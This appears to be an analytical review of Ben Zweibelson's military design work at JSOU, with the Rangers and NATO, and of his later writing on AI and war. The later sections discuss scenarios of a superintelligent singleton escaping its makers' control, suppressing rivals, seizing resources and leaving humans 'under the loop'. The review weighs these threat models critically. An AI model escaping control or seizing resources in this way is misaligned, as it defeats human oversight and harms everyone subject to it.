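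Zweibelson doesn't expect any of the four futures to come true. He quotes the organisational theorist Haridimos Tsoukas, who says that such scenarios are valuable because they unsettle an organisation's usual assumptions. The square can do that, but its rules are loose. A future with nothing in common with A would have no border, no insurgents and no headquarters, so someone has to decide which features count. "Opposite" is also vague, because the opposite of a border sealed by the headquarters could be an open border or one sealed by the insurgents. The results will therefore depend heavily on the team and its facilitator.

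Zweibelson presents the square as a simplified substitute for fuller scenario planning and recommends repeating it several times. Unlike the quad charts he used in Kabul, it lets a team begin with a single idea, without first having to agree on which tensions matter most. He reports that SAMS, various war colleges and the National Security Space Institute now teach JSOU's approach to multiple futures.

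### Project Galahad

JSOU also helped the 75th Ranger Regiment, the Army's main force for large raids, set up a permanent design cell called Project Galahad. Zweibelson wrote about the cell with Major John Stanczak and Captain Peyton Talbott in "Designing at the cutting edge of battle" (2021), an article for the *Special Operations Journal*. He published the article's introduction in *New Design Case Study between 75th Ranger Regiment and JSOU*. Stanczak led the cell, Talbott was its operations officer, and Zweibelson worked for the school that supported it, so all three had a stake in its success.

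In 2017 the regiment's commander, Colonel Brandon Tegtmeier, was dissatisfied with his staff. The regiment had been continuously deployed since October 2001, and the staff had become very good at running one rotation after another. But it struggled to focus on anything that didn't fit an Army planning model. Like most military staffs, it was divided into directorates on a nineteenth-century Prussian pattern.

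Tegtmeier had a small team study the question for several months, and it proposed two options. He could break up the directorates and regroup the whole staff around his priorities, or he could leave them in place and add a team that worked only on the hardest problems. The planners thought the first option was better, but it might have caused chaos in the regiment's dealings with other units, and the new groups could have become as closed as the old ones. The regiment chose the second option.

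The cell reported directly to the commander. It had no set limits on budget, travel or schedule, and its members did not have to attend the staff's routine meetings. They developed solutions and left the staff to carry them out. For *Inside Project Galahad*, Peterson (2021) interviewed a former member, Lieutenant Colonel Adam Armstrong, an infantry officer with a physics degree and almost ten years in the regiment. His colleagues included a major who had studied music, a master sergeant with an MBA and a young officer who had been a Ranger for only a year. They took courses in critical thinking and in basic and advanced design, covered the walls with whiteboards, and switched off their phones and computers for what they called "deep thought sessions".

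Peterson names only one product of the cell's work, a personnel programme called Phalanx. The cell noticed that the qualities of a good Ranger are not always those that the Army promotes. Rangers also need higher education for their careers, for example, but have to fit it around the regiment's relentless pace. On the cell's recommendation, the regiment started Phalanx as part of its efforts to recruit and keep soldiers. Armstrong credits the programme with a healthier unit culture, but the article has no figures on recruitment or retention. Tegtmeier's successor, Colonel Todd Brown, also praised the cell, and his opinion is better evidence than Tegtmeier's because Brown had not founded it.

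Even if Phalanx worked, design may not have been the reason. A handful of carefully chosen people with direct access to the commander and no routine meetings would probably have produced something useful by any method. The regiment also added a design office alongside an unchanged staff instead of making the reorganisation its own inquiry had favoured, which is a modest change for what Zweibelson and his co-authors call an act of creative destruction. Limiting the change was probably sensible for a unit at war. Armstrong himself says that the normal chain of command works well when time is short and that planners have to put "meat on the bones" of a design.

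Their introduction also quotes a retired command sergeant major, Michael Hall, who credits design with creating the first modern Ranger battalion in the mid-1970s. That was about twenty years before Naveh developed his method. If every bold change in a military organisation counts as design, it is hard to see what JSOU's courses added.

### The case for design in NATO

*Designing a NATO That Thinks Differently for 21st Century Complex Challenges* (Porkoláb and Zweibelson, 2018) gives a better answer to the idea that armies have always done design. Zweibelson and Imre Porkoláb, a Hungarian colonel, grant that creative commanders of the past were probably doing something similar, but say that they did it without any structure, so it appeared only sporadically and near the top of the hierarchy. They wanted design to be made a regular skill by Allied Command Transformation, the NATO headquarters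 in Norfolk, Virginia, that works on changing the alliance's forces.

The article's main diagram comes from a whiteboard drawing Zweibelson made in May 2017 during a three-hour session with the headquarters' senior leaders. It classifies military thinking by whether it is structured and whether it converges on established answers or diverges from them. Planners are structured and convergent, mavericks are unstructured and divergent, and rituals and customs are unstructured and convergent. The authors argued that NATO had plenty of all three but lacked people trained to diverge in a structured way.

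They thought the gap mattered because NATO's planning process dated from the Cold War, when both sides were industrial states with conventional armies. Russia had since combined soldiers without insignia, propaganda and cyberattacks, and in the Balkans Russian pressure, organised crime, radical Islamist groups and refugee movements were affecting one another. Because NATO had to keep operating while it changed, they proposed dividing the work between its two strategic commands. Allied Command Operations would concentrate on current work, and Allied Command Transformation would experiment and pass on what it learned.

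Porkoláb and Zweibelson suggested courses in Norfolk and at the NATO School in Oberammergau, Germany, along with travelling teams of instructors. Selected staff would study design before taking up their NATO posts, then form the core of a design community in their own forces when they rotated home. Designers would hand their ideas to planners, who would report back on what happened in the field. Porkoláb and Zweibelson expected the start-up costs to be minimal compared with those of new hardware.

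They say they are not promoting any particular method, but one of the formats they suggest is a series of five-day packages, and their example is the JSOU courses that Zweibelson ran as a contractor. They give good reasons to think NATO's old process was under strain, but no case in which staff with design training handled such a situation better.

In a 2019 interview with IBM, which OTH Journal published, Zweibelson said he expected more demand for a single doctrine or a dominant form of design, particularly where partners have to act together. He thought meeting that demand might be counterproductive, because each country's forces should develop their own approach. NATO needs a common language, and it is not obvious how a design school could provide one without producing the uniformity he dislikes.

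### Oberammergau and the allied schools

In the same interview, Zweibelson said that the NATO School was introducing a design course that summer, using JSOU's method. He had already lectured at Oberammergau in 2018. It is unclear whether the course took place, and there is no sign that it became a lasting part of the school's programme. A biography that Federal News Network published in October 2019, just after the course was due, mentions the 2018 lectures but no course. His 2023 author's note only lists NATO among the many forces he has worked with.

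His work with the Canadian Forces College in Toronto is better documented. The college added design to its courses in 2013, and Zweibelson helped teach it in 2015 and 2016, when students used the semiotic square. He returned to lecture in 2018. In *The Military Design Movement*, a set of slides for the college, Zweibelson (2017) urged the Canadians to keep mixing methods, publish their research openly and invest in people who would practise design throughout their careers. One slide compares a merchant, who has a map and a compass, with an explorer, who has a compass and has reached the edge of the map. Zweibelson wrote that merchants tend to misunderstand explorers' discoveries because they are looking for things already on the map.

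The Dutch army adopted design in 2013 for its mid-career officers and its Land Warfare Centre. Zweibelson discussed design with senior people at the centre and wrote about the Dutch effort in 2015. The Dutch had largely followed the US Army's version, which he had spent years criticizing. In Poland, the War Studies University in Warsaw began teaching design in 2016 in partnership with JSOU. Przybyło, the critic of SOD, is at the same university.

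Zweibelson told IBM that formal design education had grown considerably over the previous year. He listed many countries, but their levels of commitment varied widely. The Canadians had a course, the Danes had been hosting lectures, and the French were "looking at" design for their cadets. Interest was clearly spreading, but a lecture by a visiting American doesn't mean that an army has changed how it thinks.

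### Why schools resisted

Zweibelson told IBM that a disruptive design course will probably upset the faculty, the committees that approve the curriculum and many of the students. He said this had already happened at the Canadian Forces College, in a case Paul Mitchell had written about. He mentioned similar trouble in Australia, at Fort Leavenworth, at the National Defense University in Washington and even within USSOCOM.

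Zweibelson says military schools sincerely want innovation but are afraid of a course that looks different from the others. They ask for a course that will disrupt the institution, then expect it to have the same metrics, student critiques and effects as their existing courses. He calls this a total paradox. Moss also describes the resistance as immense and gives a simpler reason for it, that experiments are frightening for people whose business is the use of force. This is a fair point in the schools' favour, since a bad idea from a design course could get people killed. Moss was more hopeful about the long run because people who believed in design had been rising in rank.

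The teaching may also have been at fault. In the interview, Zweibelson complained of "hacks" who had joined the movement for money or attention. He also called them "parrots", Naveh's name for people who can use the terms but can't explain them. If such people were teaching design, some students were right to reject what they heard. Zweibelson didn't say how a school should tell whether a course fails because it is disruptive or because it is bad. Schools use metrics and student critiques partly to find out.

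JSOU's basic course also suggests that the paradox is only partial. Like many other military courses, it has fixed hours, a seat limit and outside accreditation. Either the course is as disruptive as Zweibelson wanted, which would show that a school can teach design in an ordinary format, or the format has made it less disruptive and JSOU made the same compromise that he criticized elsewhere.

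## What does Zweibelson do at US Space Command, and what has he written there about AI and war?

At JSOU, Zweibelson had to fit design into a school's timetable. He then moved to US Space Command, where he directs the Strategic Innovation Group (SIG). Like the Rangers' Project Galahad, the group answers directly to a commander. It was based in Colorado Springs as of July 2024, according to The Business of Government. US Space Command runs military operations from about 100 kilometres above the Earth out to the Moon, while the US Space Force is the armed service that supplies the people, training and equipment.

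### The Strategic Innovation Group

In his 2024 interview with The Business of Government, Zweibelson said that armed forces value stability, predictability and precedent, which makes it hard for them to innovate. The group's role is to introduce unfamiliar perspectives and methods so that leaders can consider new possibilities without upending the institution. This is a milder aim than he had in 2011, when he suggested that the Army fit its planning process into design.

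The group's work is not public. The interview summary names no project, and Zweibelson's articles from these years describe none, so readers have nothing like the Afghan force plan to examine. His *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (2023) does recount one discussion at a Space Command conference in Colorado in May 2022. Adam Cutler, IBM's head of design for AI, gave a keynote, and someone asked what kept him up at night. Cutler told the story of two Facebook chatbots that had developed their own language, which their programmers could not follow, and the audience laughed. Zweibelson allows that the story may be overblown. He doesn't say whether his group had any part in the event.

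The latest dated source that names Zweibelson as director is the author's note to his article *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published on 12 February 2026. Stanford Law School's *Rethinking Conflict in Space*, an undated listing for a past event, also gives him that title. Neither source shows whether he still held the post in late 2026. None of his writing on AI is presented as the command's position. The February article carries a disclaimer that the views are the author's alone, and so does the journal that published his 2023 articles.

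### War in orbit

Zweibelson argues that ideas about war developed for land, sea and air do not transfer directly to space, because of its size, its hostile environment and the way objects move there. He told The Business of Government that popular films and television mislead people about these conditions. Pixar's *WALL-E*, for example, makes debris look easy to fly through, though real debris travels much too fast for that.

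The interview summary also wrongly says that celestial mechanics differs fundamentally from physics on Earth, though the wording may be the interviewer's. The mistake is awkward because Zweibelson campaigns against Newtonian thinking, and Newton showed that the same laws govern a falling object and the Moon. A satellite's path is one of the most predictable things a military staff has to plan around, so Zweibelson's argument about unpredictable systems has to rest on the behavior of the people who own the satellites.

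In the 2026 article, he makes a more specific argument about the possibility that Russia will put a nuclear weapon into low Earth orbit. On the ground, nuclear powers deter one another because each can strike back. In orbit, Zweibelson writes, one state could destroy everyone else's satellites, and a rival could not prevent this by placing its own bomb in orbit. He adds that this would change once states had spread enough of their power through the space between the Earth and the Moon.

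He is right that matching the weapon would be useless, but the victim could still retaliate on the ground, and the attacker would lose its own satellites too. In a fictional scenario at the end of the article, Russia detonates four such weapons, and other countries impose sanctions but lack the will to agree on military action.

Zweibelson also expects space to be one of the first places where machines replace people. In *Whale Songs* he quotes Jaan Tallinn, a Skype developer, who said that exploring space with probes is much cheaper than sending "cans of meat".

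### How people leave the loop

*Whale Songs* is the second of two articles that Zweibelson published together in the *Journal of Advanced Military Studies* in 2023. The title comes from Elon Musk, who said human speech would sound to a fast computer like the slow wheezing of whales. The article describes four positions a person can have relative to the "loop" of deciding, acting and reviewing the result.

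A person *in* the loop has to approve anything important, as a drone operator does before a strike. A person *on* the loop supervises a machine that acts by itself. For example, an air defence system might shoot down incoming rockets automatically but wait for a decision about a large aircraft. Zweibelson uses *behind* the loop for what others call "out of the loop", where the machine acts too fast for anyone to intervene. He expects hypersonic missiles and drone swarms to push armies towards using such machines. People could also end up *under* the loop, with a superior intelligence making every important decision for them.

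The first two arrangements already exist, and the move from the first to the second is the best-supported part of the forecast. *Human-Machine Teaming 2030-2040*, a forecast on the US Defense Department's website, also describes it as highly likely that many important systems, including command and control, will have moved well towards on-the-loop control by 2040.

Zweibelson's main historical example gives his argument less support. In 1958 the United States switched on SAGE, a computer network for air defence, because jet bombers had become too fast for staffs working by hand. By the time it was completed in 1963, Soviet missiles had made it largely obsolete. Weapons kept getting faster, yet he acknowledges that people remained the ultimate decision makers and that this has changed little since. Governments have been under pressure to hand decisions to machines as weapons get faster, but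 for more than sixty years they have resisted that pressure where the stakes were highest.

In Zweibelson's account, people move from behind the loop to under it only with general AI, meaning a system that can match people at any task. He charts the change by whether people understand what the machines are doing ("witting" or "unwitting") and whether they accept it ("willing" or "unwilling"). At first, success makes people more willing and attacks by enemy AI make them less so. Between about 2040 and 2080 they gradually become unwitting. They may still sit at the controls, but they no longer understand what they are supervising. From about 2075 a superior intelligence might protect or oppress them.

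The article's most useful idea is the distinction between having a seat and understanding the decision. The dates are much less reliable. Zweibelson took them from a survey of experts reported by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and he wrote that the worst outcome could be half a century or several centuries away.

### What a singleton would do to war

The companion article, Zweibelson's *The Singleton Paradox* (2023), is about what might sit on top of the loop. A singleton is Bostrom's term for a single decision-making power at the highest level that no rival can check and that can solve all major global co-ordination problems. A world government could qualify, but Zweibelson observes that no ruler or ideology has become one in forty centuries. He thinks a superintelligent AI or people with radically enhanced minds are likelier candidates.

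He argues that an AI which reached human level might quickly improve itself far beyond that level. It would then escape its makers' control, because a lesser intelligence cannot contain a greater one. The first such system would probably stop any rival from reaching the same level, and it would end up making decisions for everyone.

Each of these steps depends on an assumption. The first is that self-improvement does not soon run into limits of hardware, data or slow experiments in the physical world. The second is that superior intelligence beats any restriction, although a confined system's chances of escape also depend on what it is connected to. Zweibelson concedes that clever precautions might delay an escape. The third is that the leading system has a decisive lead and a reason to use it. If several systems arrived at about the same time, or if the first had no interest in the others,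 there could be superintelligence without a singleton. He considers a war between two such systems, but he has one of them win.

Zweibelson calls several things paradoxes. One is that a singleton could end war for good or set off the most destructive war in history, which is a very wide range of outcomes but not a paradox. He comes closer when he points out that a state would build such a machine for its own security and, if it succeeded, could no longer tell whether it was secure. He compares people under a singleton to ants in a museum, whose colony seems to them just like one in the wild. The people might be free, deceived or in a zoo with bars they could not perceive.

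Zweibelson's claim about the end of war follows almost directly from the definition. If war is organised violence between groups with political aims, it needs at least two sides that can decide to fight, and a world with a true singleton has only one. He also thinks people maintain war through shared belief, as they do money, and recalls how Iraqi banknotes with Saddam Hussein's face became worthless in 2003. A nonhuman mind would have no need to keep the concept of war. It might abolish war, allow people limited wars among themselves, breed them as soldiers for expansion into space, or exterminate them.

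Zweibelson's claims about the machine's motives are in some tension. He insists that a superintelligence would be unfathomable, and he criticizes films for giving their machines human logic. Yet he expects a singleton to suppress its rivals and seize resources, much as an ambitious empire would. He could reply that we can predict this behaviour without knowing the machine's goal, because more resources and fewer rivals are useful for almost any goal. He hints at this when he writes that a singleton would expand "for whatever purpose" it sought, but he doesn't develop the argument.

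The two articles also differ on whether people could prevent this. *The Singleton Paradox* treats an international alliance against singletons as the most far-fetched scenario, because humanity has never stopped such a technology. In *Whale Songs*, Zweibelson writes that movements against nuclear weapons inspired many capable states to hold off on building them, and he suggests that similar activism might contain or delay general AI. His better reason for pessimism is that AI research lacks the radiation and specialised machinery that help inspectors find a nuclear programme.

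He also expects violent resistance, and his model for it is the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental movement that the FBI declared the top domestic terror threat in 2001. The movement had no leaders or formal hierarchy, so the rhizome describes an opponent here, though he usually recommends it to armies as a way of thinking.

### From the end of the century to 2030

Zweibelson's view of AI has changed considerably, mostly about timing. In 2019 IBM interviewed him before a defence conference in Amsterdam whose themes included AI and machine learning. In the part published by OTH Journal, which explains why defence needs design, he said technology was changing faster than society could appreciate. But he was mainly interested in how military organisations make decisions, and did not suggest that machines might take over those decisions.

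By 2023 he was raising that possibility, though he treated it as remote. He called much of the panic about robot overlords irrational and expected people to keep doing most of the fighting for decades. In *War Becoming Phantasmal* (2024), Zweibelson proposed that people and advanced technology might together produce forms of conflict that humans could not comprehend.

In February 2026 he wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI) should arrive within a decade, and that 2027 to 2030 might be the most crucial period humanity ever has. He added that almost everything now understood about modern warfare would be irrelevant in the 2030s, or the 2040s at the latest.

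Progress in AI was a good reason to revise the dates. Zweibelson divides opinion into "boomers", who think AI will remain a tool under human control, "doomers", who expect catastrophe, and "groomers", who hope to manage AGI's arrival. He noted that the boomers could still take some comfort from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of several thousand very hard questions, on which the best score he cited was 44.4%. By his figures, though, the scores of OpenAI's models had already risen from 26% to 42%. That is fast progress, but the test doesn't measure whether a machine would seize control of a state.

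Some of the acceleration comes from a change of definition. In 2023 Zweibelson distinguished human-level AI from superintelligence. The 2026 article first treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, but later says that going from AGI to a superintelligent singleton might take less than a year. This makes it hard to tell which event he expects by 2030.

The boomer category has a similar problem. It groups people who doubt that AI will progress much further with people who believe that the nature of war never changes, but these are separate beliefs. A follower of Clausewitz could expect AGI in 2028 and still think that states will use it for political ends.

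Zweibelson counters that view with "techno-eschatology", which adapts Rapoport's philosophy of war as a struggle towards history's final goal. In Zweibelson's version, AGI brings on the last battle. The last war might be "phantasmal", meaning it attacks a society's shared sense of what is real. In one of his scenarios, 80% of Taiwan's people suddenly stop wanting to resist unification with China. The only pattern outsiders can find is that the remaining 20% seem not to use certain social media or have much access to computers.

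His practical advice is more conventional. He wants secrecy, export controls on advanced chips, sanctions, and critical infrastructure on American soil. These are mostly Cold War tools, though the article's abstract says conventional strategic frameworks cannot contain AGI. Following Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he thinks the United States needs a lead of one or two years over China, since three to six months might leave too little time to work safely. A longer lead would help only if the United States used the time to learn how to control AGI, and Zweibelson doubts that anyone can.

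Zweibelson also suggests that a nuclear power might attack a rival that was about to reach AGI, while the rival was still vulnerable. If so, an open American effort to win the race to AGI could provoke an attack. He acknowledges that fear of losing may lead democracies to take reckless risks, but he still recommends that they try to finish first.

### Who is in control?

A more basic objection to the loop is that it treats people and AI systems as separate. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that they share agency, which arises from their interaction, so studying them separately misses how decisions are made. Zweibelson's diagrams show the person as separate from the machine, and further from the centre as the machine improves.

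Suppose an officer has ten seconds to approve each target a system recommends, and always approves. He is in the loop but controls very little. Another officer spends months deciding what an automatic defence system may fire at, and under what conditions. Her decisions shape every shot, even though she is behind the loop when the system fires. If the brief is right, people could lose control long before the dates in *Whale Songs*, even while every diagram still showed them in charge. They could also keep much of that control after the machine had begun to act alone.

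Zweibelson's distinction between witting and unwitting people partly anticipates this, since his unwitting supervisor resembles the first officer. His reply is stronger for superintelligence, because rules written in advance control a machine only while it follows them, and his whole concern is with a machine that can choose its own ends. The brief's argument is therefore more useful for the systems that armies are buying now, and his for systems that might replace them. In 2026 he also answered people who say that humans will always be in the loop or could simply cut off the power, calling this a hope that old strategies would still work. That is fair, but his claim that containment must eventually fail is also unproven.

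In *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from a book on AI and war, Scharre accepts that battle could become too fast for people to follow, but recommends humility about the details. He points out that in 1913, ten years after the first powered flight, armies used aircraft mainly for reconnaissance, with no hint of the bomber fleets to come. Zweibelson recalls that shortly before the Wright brothers flew, the *New York Times* had put the aeroplane ten million years away, and he concludes that strategists should take fantastic ideas seriously. The history of flight supports both men. It is a good reason to prepare for machines that outthink generals, though it is a poor basis for predicting what goals those machines will have or when they will arrive.
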